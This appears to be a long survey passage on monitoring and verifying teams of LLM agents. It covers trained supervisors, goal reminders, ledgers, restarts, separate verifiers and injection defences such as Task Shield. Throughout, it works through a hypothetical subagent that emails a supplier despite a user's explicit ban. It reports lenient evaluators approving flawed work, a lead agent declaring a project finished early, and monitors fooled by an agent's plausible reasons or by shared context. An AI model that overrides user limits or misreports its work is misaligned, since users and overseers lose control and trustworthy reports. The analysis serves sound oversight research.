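In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to monitor teams without correcting them. After each turn, the model outputs either a signal to continue or an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the responsible agent. It is meant to detect the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have turned a failure into a success.

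The training data contains about 2,300 team runs in mathematics, coding and research. Some failures occurred naturally, and the researchers created others by inserting an error into a good run. The model first learned from pairs of records that differed by one turn. The correct verdict was "continue" just before the decisive error and an alarm just after it. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to locate the error more precisely.

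On test runs built in the same way, AgentForesight identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of good ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the comparison that wasn't trained for this task, identified the right step in 54.0% and raised a false alarm in 43.2%. Training made a much larger difference to false alarms than to finding errors. AgentForesight was less accurate on research tasks than on mathematics and coding. The tests stopped at the alarm, so they don't show whether a team could recover afterwards.

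The supplier run shows a problem with this training data too. A run counts as good if it has a correct final result, valid tool calls, and turns that fit their declared subgoals. A run with the forbidden email could pass all three checks, since the email fits the subgoal "get delivery data", and the model would learn to let such runs continue.

In *MAS-Gate*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor that can also change the team's work. Their Editor, based on Qwen3-8B, reviews each agent's output before later agents use it. It can leave the run unchanged, repeat the agent's step, add a warning to the output, rerun an earlier agent, guide a later one or insert an extra subtask. It can intervene only once per run.

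The Editor's reward for an intervention is

r = c₁ − c₀ + 0.1 × (I₁ − I₀) − C

The outcome scores c₁ and c₀ are for the runs with and without the intervention. I₁ and I₀ estimate how much the agents' outputs contributed to the correct answer in each run, and C is the penalty for the intervention, from 0.03 for a note to 0.12 for rerunning an earlier agent. Leaving the run alone gives a reward of 0. Ignoring the small contribution term, repeating a step gives a reward of 0.92 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and −0.08 if it changes nothing. Unlike the steering agent, the Editor can't get a positive reward just because its other possible interventions would have been worse.

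In one run, the team had to find out who helped a monorail company with its bond financing. The first agent identified the company but not the helper. The Editor had it repeat the search, and this time it found the right answer, the State of Nevada. Without the intervention, the team named a federal agency. The Editor didn't tell the agent what had gone wrong, so part of the improvement may have been luck.

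Across six benchmarks, the team with the trained Editor averaged 47.9, compared with 33.5 and 34.1 when larger untrained models did the Editor's job. The best alternative method scored 44.2. The comparison doesn't include the same team without an Editor, so we can't tell whether the untrained models harmed the team or just helped it less than the trained Editor did.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a trained supervisor for single coding agents that comes closer to what the supplier case needs. HiSentinel checks each action before it runs and can allow it, send the agent back with advice, or pause to ask a person for information, permission or a preference. During training, a larger model judged recorded actions with access to what happened next, and the small supervisor learned to reproduce those judgements from the earlier context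 alone. HiSentinel raised task completion by up to 14 percentage points on one coding benchmark and by up to 10 on another whose tasks left out important details.

HiSentinel could in principle stop the email and ask the manager before anyone sent it, provided that it had the manager's original request.

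## Restating the goal during a run

A trained supervisor writes a new note for each problem it finds. Repeating the user's request to the agents is simpler, since it requires no training and often no second model. Every form of this correction works by changing the text in an agent's context.

### What changes in the model's input

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The usual history, with a copy of the user's request added near the end |
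| Attachment to each delegation | In a subagent's first message, the user's request word for word, followed by the subagent's part of the job |
| Ledger or plan file | The current task and plan, which the software stores outside the conversation and inserts at each round |
| Reminder from a monitor | The usual history until a monitor flags a step, then the request and an explanation of the problem |
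| Restart | The request and a short summary of the work so far, without the old history |

In the supplier case, repeating the request to the orchestrator might not have helped, because only the subagent lacked the ban. Attaching the manager's full request to the instruction "get delivery data" would have given the subagent the ban before it opened its email tool. Sun and colleagues' handoff experiment supports this approach, since the executor never took the forbidden action when the handoff included the obstacle unchanged. The attachment should also mark which part of the job belongs to the subagent, or the subagent may try to do all of it.

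### Repeating the prompt

Jia and colleagues compared Task Shield with prompt sandwiching, a much simpler defence that repeats the user's prompt after the material the agent has read. Each cell shows the rate without a defence, then the rate with prompt sandwiching.

| Model | Task success with no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.07% → 84.54% | 50.08% → 67.25% | 47.69% → 27.82% |
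| GPT-4o mini | 68.04% → 65.98% | 49.92% → 51.03% | 27.19% → 9.38% |

The first column covers 97 tasks with one trial each, so GPT-4o completed 15 more tasks and GPT-4o mini two fewer. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. GPT-4o improved on travel, office and banking tasks but not on messaging tasks. Since these runs contained no attack, the reminder seems to have helped with ordinary lapses too.

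Task Shield also repeats the user's tasks, but only in its feedback after it flags something. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed fewer tasks with Task Shield than with constant repetition, but Task Shield stopped far more attacks. Task Shield can block a tool call even when the agent would ignore a reminder.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders in longer conversations. Three open models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities match. Reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the responses by 16% to 27%.

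Drift in these conversations tended to level off instead of growing without limit. Dongre and colleagues modelled the change in divergence D from one turn to the next as

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t

If b is negative, divergence settles around D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.202 and b was −1.432, so D* was about 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6, but for the larger Llama 3.1 70B the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. In some conversations, drift resumed after the reminder. The models are old and were playing customers, so the results are only a rough guide to teams of agents that use tools.

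### Debates that drift with the task in view

Repeating the task can't do much if the agents already have it in front of them. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) studied debates in which three agents with different expert roles discussed a problem for seven rounds and voted on an answer after each round. The debates drifted even though every agent's prompt contained the task at every turn, along with the current solution and the previous round of discussion.

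The researchers measured this by scoring the answer after each round against the correct one:

FOCUS_r = M(answer in round r) − M(answer in round r − 1)

M is a score from 0 to 1. A debate has problem drift if the changes in M over several rounds add up to less than 0, and it recovers if the sum later returns to 0 or above. If a team switches from the right answer to a wrong one on a multiple-choice question, M therefore changes by −1.

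The table shows how the answers changed over seven rounds when all the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The last column is the share of drifting debates that recovered.

| Task | Better | Worse | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
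| Filling in blanks (WinoGrande) | 6.8% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| Everyday morality (ETHICS) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 45.4% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |

The high drift rates for the three writing tasks should be read with care, because the score measures similarity to a reference text and even a slightly worse choice of words counts as drift. In one translation debate, the agents had an acceptable sentence but kept discussing whether "statement" should be "claim" or "assertion". On the other tasks, drift was rarer but more serious, because it usually meant that the agents abandoned a correct answer.

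Eight human experts then examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35 contained task non-compliance, which covers going off topic and ignoring instructions. A reminder of the task seems most likely to help with this last problem.

For detection during a debate, Becker and colleagues had the same model compare the solutions from consecutive rounds. On MMLU-Pro this judge caught 57% of the drift, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. To test repairs separately from this weak detector, the researchers used the correct answers to identify drift as it happened. They then tried two responses:

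- A fourth agent gave feedback on the discussion, using a list of common errors such as repetition and excessive criticism.
- The program deleted the drifting round and had the agents generate it again.

Out of 373 debates, an average of 49.0 drifted without intervention, 39.7 with feedback and 35.7 with regeneration. Feedback reduced the number of debates that drifted by 19% and regeneration by 27%. The 31% reduction that the paper highlights for feedback is for weaker agents.

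Prolonged debate reduced the accuracy of the weaker Qwen2 7B agents by 3.66%. With the judge deciding when to intervene, feedback cut this loss to 0.08%. For Llama, regeneration worked better and cut the loss from 4.65% to 2.59%. Judging and feedback together increased the computation needed for a debate by 8.5%. A user could also avoid much of the loss by ending the debate after the first round, but would then give up the improvements in the table's second column.

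### Ledgers and plan files

A ledger keeps the goal outside the conversation, so that a long discussion can't bury it. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes an early version, in which an orchestrator leads a team that browses the web, reads files and writes code. It keeps two ledgers and uses them as follows:

1. The orchestrator fills a task ledger with known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses.
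2. It adds a step-by-step plan.
3. At each round it reads the task ledger and the current conversation, then answers five questions. Is the request complete? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What instruction should that agent get?
4. The answers form the progress ledger. If they indicate a loop or a lack of progress, a counter goes up.
5. When the counter exceeds 2, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and revises the task ledger and plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again.

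According to *AgentX* (2025), every agent in this system receives the fact sheet and the plan, but not the other agents' full contexts. A ban on contacting suppliers would therefore reach the subagent if the orchestrator had recorded it. But a ban doesn't clearly belong in any of the four categories of facts, and none of the five questions covers the user's limits. So the team could email the supplier and still make progress and complete the table.

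Later ledgers have added other safeguards. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user must approve any revised plan, which gives them a chance to notice a missing constraint. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a ledger for mathematical research that records an ID, task, owner and status for each item. Software checks that these fields are complete, so an agent can't report vague progress instead of filling them in. This helps with forgotten work, but the user's limits would need their own field to be protected in the same way.

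*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system for playing puzzle games in which ordinary software compiles the plan and stores it outside the model's context. Removing the store raised the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan from 0.00 to 1.00. Some increase was expected, because Arjmandi scored the agent against a plan it could no longer read. The comparison covers one game, with only two scorable runs without the store. The system also never completed a level in any of its 52 runs, and an agent can follow a plan perfectly but still fail the task if the plan is bad.

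### Shared context in DriCo

*Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective* (Park, Kang and Kwon, ICML 2026) addresses another kind of drift, coordination drift, in which agents that each see only part of the situation make reasonable decisions that gradually stop fitting together. Its system, DriCo, has a coordinator that collects the agents' observations and proposed subgoals, summarises the team's state in a shared context and assigns roles. Each agent then plans from its role, its own observations and this summary.

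DriCo counts three signs of drift: incompatible subgoals, duplicated subgoals and repeated actions. If the total passes a threshold, the coordinator revises the shared context and prompts the affected agents for new subgoals. DriCo's training favours summaries that lead to less drift by this measure.

The tests used a version of Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. According to the project's page, *DriCo* (2026), the system reached 55% success and 70% progress with Qwen 2.5 7B on one kitchen layout, more than any alternative in that setting. Removing the shared context hurt performance more than removing the interventions or the training.

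This is good evidence for giving the agents a common view of their work, but the shared context isn't a copy of the user's request. A team could divide up the suppliers and email each one once without conflict, duplication or loops. DriCo's measure would then be low even though the team had broken the ban three times.

### Anchoring in a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger gains, but they come from a simulation. Rath modelled 847 business workflows and tracked a stability index based on factors such as consistent tool use and agreement between agents. Over 200 interactions, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 without correction and to 0.86 with "adaptive behavioral anchoring". Rath reports this as a 70.4% reduction in drift, or 81.5% when anchoring was combined with two other methods.

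These percentages describe a simulation based on Rath's assumptions, not a working team of agents. The anchoring also differs from restating the goal, because it adds examples of the agent's early behaviour to the prompt, and adds more as drift increases. If the agent misunderstood the request at the start, those examples would reinforce the misunderstanding.

### Starting again from the goal

Reminding agents of the goal leaves the old history in place. Menon and colleagues found that agents often continued the drift in a history they had inherited, even when they could identify the right goal. This favours a restart, which removes the examples of drifting. Becker and colleagues applied the same idea on a smaller scale by regenerating a single round. For the stronger model, this prevented more drift than feedback did.

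The software company Cursor has used restarts on a much larger scale, in an experiment with hundreds of agents building a web browser (Fortune, January 2026). *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor's Wilson Lin, describes planners that explored the code and created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle then started fresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, but that the system still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". Lin doesn't give a measured rate of drift with and without them.

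Cursor later tried to keep one lead agent running continuously. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that the agents regularly rewrote their notes instead of adding to them, summarised their contexts when they filled up, and had reminders about alignment in their system prompts. Cursor also removed the judge. The lead agent then began to pause at random, do work itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin attributes this to giving one agent too many roles, which a reminder of the goal wouldn't fix.

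The design that followed gives the user's full instructions to a root planner that writes no code. Workers know only their own tasks and report concerns and deviations along with their results. This keeps detail out of the planner's context, but a worker that never receives a constraint is in the same position as the supplier subagent.

By July 2026, Cursor had added a shared guide that agents write for each other. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the software inserts the guide's index into every agent's context at the start. Cursor compared its old and new systems by having them rebuild the SQLite database from its manual. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. Cursor had changed many things at once, including how agents share design decisions and resolve conflicts,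 so the improvement can't be credited to the guide.

The success of a restart also depends on the summary that replaces the history. If the agent that drifted writes the summary, it may present its new direction as settled. It would be safer to take the goal directly from the user's messages and limit the summary to things the next agent can check, such as which files exist and which tests pass.

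### What a reminder costs

Suppose the software adds a 200-token goal after every tenth step of a 300-step run. That makes 30 copies, or 6,000 extra tokens. But if the model rereads its whole context at every step, it reads the first copy 290 more times, the second 280 times, and so on:

200 × (290 + 280 + … + 10 + 0) = 200 × 4,350 = 870,000 token reads

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 45 million tokens over the 300 steps, and the reminders add roughly 2% to that. Caching would lower the price of most of these reads. The software could also show each reminder for one step and then remove it, which would bring the total for reminders back down to 6,000 tokens read.

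Attaching the goal to each delegation also adds few tokens. With 20 subagents taking 15 steps each, a 200-token request adds 60,000 token reads. A restart can save money. Restarting the 300-step run halfway through would reduce its token reads from 45 million to about 23 million, plus those needed to read the summary and redo any work it left out.

### When the restated goal is wrong

A model that paraphrases the manager's request might write "compare the delivery times of the three suppliers" and omit the ban. Every later reminder would repeat the incomplete version, and agents would have no reason to doubt it. Software can avoid this by copying the user's words exactly. If the request is too long to repeat in full, the software could copy only the constraints word for word and summarise the rest.

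Repeating the user's goal word for word can't supply a limit that the user never stated. Cursor told its agents to build a browser from scratch, but they still used some existing libraries. The instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use, which corrected the problem.

Another mistake is to remind a subagent only of its subtask. If the software treats the first message in each agent's context as the goal, the supplier subagent will get the reminder "get delivery data". If this arrives just after the search of the order records has failed, it could make the email more likely. The software has to take the reminder from the user's messages and include the subtask separately.

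The user may also change the goal during the run. Suppose the manager writes, "Leave out the third supplier, we no longer use them." Repeating the original request would send the team back to look for a figure nobody needs. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes newer models as easier to redirect without losing progress, but in a team the correction also has to reach every subagent with a copy of the old request.

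One solution is to have the software base every reminder on a single current version of the goal. When the user changes the goal, the software updates that version and sends it to the active subagents, or restarts them if their work no longer applies. Only the user's messages should be able to change it. Otherwise an orchestrator that had drifted from the user's task could record "complete the table by any available means" as the new goal, and each reminder would direct the rest of the team toward it.

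## Giving verification to a separate agent

A reminder restates the goal to an agent but leaves the agent to judge whether its own work meets that goal. Many teams give this judgement to a verifier, an agent whose only role is to decide whether work meets its requirements.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), a March post by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes a team that builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. It has three agents:

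- The planner expands the prompt into a product specification. It mostly leaves out technical detail, because an early mistake there would carry through to everything built on it.
- The generator writes the code, one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The evaluator operates the running application through a tool that controls a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would and also tests the database.

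Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on a contract. One contract had 27 criteria for a single editing screen. After the sprint, the evaluator grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

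Rajasekaran compared this team with a single agent on a request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right, but its games didn't respond to the player. The team's games worked, although one level had a wall that the player couldn't jump past. The team cost more than 20 times as much. It also worked from a much longer specification, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

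Agents tend to praise their own work, and giving evaluation to a separate agent didn't remove this leniency by itself. Early evaluators found real problems, then reasoned that the problems were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. The grading became reasonable after several rounds of this tuning.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the finished build. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record anything. But the newer model could do more tasks reliably by itself, and for those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead.

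This design can also miss drift, because an evaluator that works only from the plan can't detect that the plan has moved away from the user's request. The game-maker prompt asked for a level editor, a sprite (character image) editor, character behaviours and a test mode. The planner, which was told to be ambitious, expanded this into 16 features, including music, AI design tools and shareable links. Rajasekaran wanted that expansion, but in a team where the user didn't, such an evaluator would enforce the additions as strictly as the user's own requirements.

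### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

Verification problems account for 23.5% of failures in MAST, Cemri and colleagues' failure taxonomy. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists these as incorrect verification, where a check gave the wrong answer (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), and stopping too early (6.2%).

The same paper found incorrect verification in 66% of its failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of the successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because a failed run contains more bad work for an agent to approve by mistake.

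A verifier can also reject good work, and the two errors interact when the worker tries again after each rejection. Let g be the share of attempts that are good, a the verifier's chance of approving a bad attempt, and b its chance of rejecting a good one. If the attempts are independent, then

share of approved work that is good = g(1 − b) / [g(1 − b) + (1 − g)a]

average number of attempts = 1 / [g(1 − b) + (1 − g)a]

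With g = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, 82% of the approved work is good and the worker needs 1.8 attempts on average. If b rises to 0.5, the worker needs 2.9 attempts and only 71% of the approved work is good. Rejecting good work adds attempts and also lowers the share of approved work that is good, because bad work gets more chances to pass. Useful feedback should raise g from one attempt to the next, but a mistaken objection can lower it, as happened when the untrained steering agent reviewed every handoff.

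A team can make approval stricter by requiring several verifiers to agree. Suppose three independent verifiers each approve a bad attempt 20% of the time (a = 0.2) and reject a good one 10% of the time (b = 0.1). All three then approve a bad attempt 0.8% of the time and a good one 72.9% of the time. About 99% of the approved work is good, and the team needs an average of 2.7 attempts to get one approved. These figures assume that all three verifiers return a verdict.

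### A team that couldn't approve anything

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a team where that assumption failed. The agents searched for a proof that would solve an open problem about how much of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. The team had no proof-checking software for this problem, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had to approve a proof. If a verifier crashed or gave an answer the system couldn't read, the system recorded "not approved".

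Both rules are cautious, but together they blocked all twelve attempts that reached the verifiers. In ten of these, the Claude verifier returned an error or output that the software couldn't read, so approval was impossible whatever the other two verifiers decided. The runs finished normally, and the records looked the same as if all three verifiers had rejected the mathematics. Xu, Zheng and Han suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting the operator when a verdict is missing.

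The Gemini verifier may also have accepted flawed proofs. It approved three attempts that the GPT verifier rejected, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as its only verifier, the team would have announced a solution three times. No expert assessed the disputed proofs, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of checking twice.

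The rejections affected later work. An extraction program read every proof attempt and every review, and saved useful statements to a library that all the agents could search. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one review, the verifier had shown that a proof's equation gave p = 4/9, not 5/8. The program saved this correction as a separate result, with no record that it came from a refutation. Of the library's answers to the agents that wrote proofs, 11.8% included at least one of these 24 statements. Xu, Zheng and Han didn't measure whether this harmed the proofs.

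The same could happen in the supplier team. A verifier might write, "Emailing the third supplier would complete the table, but the manager ruled it out." If the team's memory keeps only the first half of that sentence, the verifier's correct objection becomes advice to email the supplier despite the ban.

### Checking intermediate steps

Partial work is harder to judge than a finished application, because a rough step can still lead to a good result. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested how much checking partial work helps in six team designs, with GPT-5 mini as the agents. Three designs (Debate, AFlow and ADAS) have a fixed structure, and three (DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Zero) adapt their structure to the question. The teams answered research questions from GAIA and competition mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025.

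At each check, the team produced three possible continuations and a verifier chose one. The researchers compared three kinds of verifier:

- A judge is a general language model, here also GPT-5 mini, that compares the candidates in words.
- A reward model has learned to give a finished answer a numerical score.
- A process reward model has learned to score an unfinished solution by how likely it is to end correctly.

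Each verifier checked either every agent's output or every full round of the team's work. These two options, across six teams and three sets of questions, give 36 settings per verifier. The averages and counts in the table come from the published scores.

| Verifier | Average score | Settings better than no verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | – |
| Judge | 51.1 | 29 of 36 |
| Reward model | 48.4 | 22 of 36 |
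| Process reward model | 45.5 | 16 of 36 |

The judge beat both alternatives in 24 of the 36 settings. On average it led the reward model by 2.7 points and the process reward model by 5.6. The process reward model did worst, although it was the only one trained on partial work. It was trained on single models' solutions to mathematics problems, which don't look much like a team's records. Choosing a continuation at random should leave the score about the same, so some of these verifiers were no better than chance.

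Even the judge didn't help reliably. On the 2024 problems, Debate scored 74.1 without the judge, 81.1 when the judge checked each agent's output, and 72.7 when it checked each round. Scores also varied widely between runs of the same setting, with a standard deviation of 15 points in one case. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so one answer changes a run's score by more than three points.

Neither checking each agent nor checking each round was clearly better. The judge averaged 51.8 when it checked each agent and 50.3 when it checked each round. Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that each team design tends to suit one level of checking, and that Debate and MAS-Zero do better with checks on whole rounds. But both of those teams averaged higher when the judge checked each agent.

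They also varied what the judge read. The average score was 53.8 with only the current step, 51.8 with the full history and 52.0 with a summary of everything. They tried the current step plus a summary of the history only on mathematics, where it scored close to the current step alone. For the team with the longest records, the full history took about 8,800 tokens per question and the summary about 650. Whether the shortest context works best probably depends on the task, because a judge can often check a step in a calculation without knowing what led to it, but can't check the supplier email without knowing about the manager's ban.

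The judge's average fell only from 51.8 to 49.9 when the older GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-5 mini, and a model trained specifically to judge reached 52.6. The checks mainly made teams more consistent on problems they could already solve some of the time. They rarely turned a problem a team had failed three times into one it solved three times, because the verifier could only choose among the team's own candidates. Rajasekaran's evaluator could also explain what was wrong, which *MAS-ProVe* didn't test.

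### Errors in central and independent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show a much larger benefit from checking. It reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. The agents in the independent teams don't communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator directs the agents and cross-checks their work before combining it.

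The paper's latest version covers 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, up from 180 in Kim and Liu's January account, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (2026). The latest version describes the two factors as "trace-level" measures, which use the tokens in the records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong.

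For wrong results, the paper defines a separate ratio:

task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

The paper puts the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent teams on 37.0% and centralised teams on 46.3%, which gives ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. The centralised teams did about as well as a single agent but took almost four times as many turns.

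Kim and colleagues also found that trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other measures of coordination. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a separate verifier, because the orchestrator also divides the work and passes on information. Those other roles may explain why agents failed to use information established earlier at a rate of only 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 24.1% in independent ones, which is the result closest to drift.

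### Verifiers that run their own checks

A verifier that only reads the record depends on what the agents chose to put there. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built one that gathers its own evidence:

1. A model breaks the worker's record and answer into separate claims.
2. Another model writes a contract listing what the task requires. It sees the task and information about the starting files, but not the worker's account or results, so the worker can't reduce the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".
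3. A critic searches for a case that satisfies the contract without completing the task, or that completes the task but breaks the contract.
4. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the evidence.
5. Ordinary software combines the results into a verdict.

Before the software passes a result, at least one check must examine the delivered files or the final state of the system, not just the worker's record. The software rejects a result only on conclusive evidence, so if a check crashes, the result is left unverified rather than rejected. This avoids the confusion between errors and rejections in *VIVA LA VIDA*.

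In one test, the verifier chose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 computer tasks. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, it chose a passing attempt 30 times. A verifier that gave numerical scores, using the same model, did so 24 times, and about 28 times in its best published setup.

The researchers also let an agent use the verifier and receive counterexamples while it worked. On the first two benchmarks below, if the agent tried to stop without a verdict, the system sent it back to work up to three times.

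| Benchmark | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the agent alone didn't get extra computation to match, so some of the gain may come from working longer. Each task ran only once per condition, and on Terminal-Bench the agent alone solved six tasks that it failed with the verifier.

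Running checks didn't stop the verifier from approving failed attempts or rejecting correct ones. In a database-recovery task, it approved a failed attempt after comparing it with the database that the agent itself had repaired. In a video-processing task, it rejected a working program for using a standard Python module that wasn't among the three named in the task. A stronger verifier model corrected some other mistakes but repeated both of these.

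Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, limit the language model to smaller questions. It extracts simple facts from the run and translates the user's requirements into logical rules, and a solver (a program that does exact logic) tests the facts against the rules. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The rules and results are:

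total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, so this passes

if flying, check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March is false, so this fails

The solver catches a one-day mismatch that a model reading the whole record might overlook. But the second rule requires less than the user's sentence does. It would accept a hotel stay that started on 18 March and left the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver applies the rule correctly, but the rule mistranslates the user's sentence. Zhou and colleagues say that mistakes in breaking down the user's intent are one of the two main sources of the method's remaining errors.

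On a benchmark of everyday tasks with user constraints, a plain judge averaged 66.2% accuracy across seven agent models. It averaged 69.8% when it could write Python checks and 74.8% with FormalJudge. On a benchmark of fabricated results, FormalJudge raised accuracy from 65.4% to 93.7%. But the correct labels came from a vote among three models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge. These figures measure agreement with that vote, so a misreading shared by all three models wouldn't count as an error.

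### Why a passed subtask can still fail the user

A set of checks proves only what its conditions cover. If φ₁ to φₙ are the conditions and c is the user's task, then passing every check establishes that the team has done the task only if

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ c

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "guarantees". In the supplier team, a verifier for the subtask "get delivery data" might require a figure for each supplier, a recent date and a source. The subagent's report meets all three conditions. Running checks wouldn't change the verdict, because the verifier could open the supplier's reply and confirm the number. A critic wouldn't find the gap either if it compared the conditions with "get delivery data", since they do cover that instruction.

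The results of subtasks can also pass verification separately but not fit together. Suppose one subagent reports a supplier's delivery time in working days and another reports a second supplier's in calendar days. Both figures are correct and have a source, but the finished table may rank the suppliers in the wrong order. A verifier can catch this only by checking the combined result.

At least one verifier should therefore base its conditions on the manager's full request and check them against both the record of tool calls and the finished table.

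## When the monitor shares the team's context

A verifier that has the manager's full request and a complete record of tool calls can still approve the supplier email because it shares the team's context or underlying model. A monitor shares the team's context when it reads the same conversation, reasoning or summaries as the agents it checks. If it also runs on the same model, changing what it reads may not be enough to prevent a shared mistake.

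### How each kind of sharing hides the email

Suppose the monitor takes part in the supplier team's conversation. When the subagent proposes the email, the monitor's context already contains the failed search and several messages that treat the empty cell as the problem to solve, so the email looks like the natural next step. Menon and colleagues showed that models often continue drift they find in another agent's history, and this monitor has the team's history in its context.

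Agents in a shared conversation also tend to accept each other's claims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent that relied on website text quoted by another agent. The lead agent filed its report with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages itself.

A team may have evidence of a mistake in its conversation and still not act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. Claude labelled the runs and no human checked a sample, so the exact counts are uncertain. The study also covered only failed runs, so it leaves out teams that noticed such evidence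 and recovered.

The agents' stated reasons can lead the monitor to miss an unauthorized action even if it reads little else. The subagent might write, "The manager needs a complete table, and asking for a delivery time is routine." Both statements may be true, but neither shows that the manager allowed the email. A monitor convinced by this argument may approve the email without checking for permission. Stated reasons may also be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

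A mistaken summary of the goal can mislead a monitor that has never seen the conversation. If the orchestrator's notes contain only "compare the delivery times of three suppliers", a monitor that relies on them will conclude that the email serves the goal. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its group a garbled or different version of the user's task. They also describe verifiers that approved a solution to the wrong task after a corrupted handoff.

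Finally, the monitor and the subagent may run on the same model. Suppose the subagent did receive the ban this time, but interpreted "do not contact the suppliers" as a ban on negotiating that allowed factual questions. The monitor could read the manager's exact words in a fresh context and still interpret them the same way.

A monitor that starts with a fresh context doesn't see the agents' conversation or their reasons, and it can read the user's original words instead of a mistaken summary. If the monitor and the agents misread those words in the same way, the team may need a different model or a person to check the work.

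### Judging an action as the model's own

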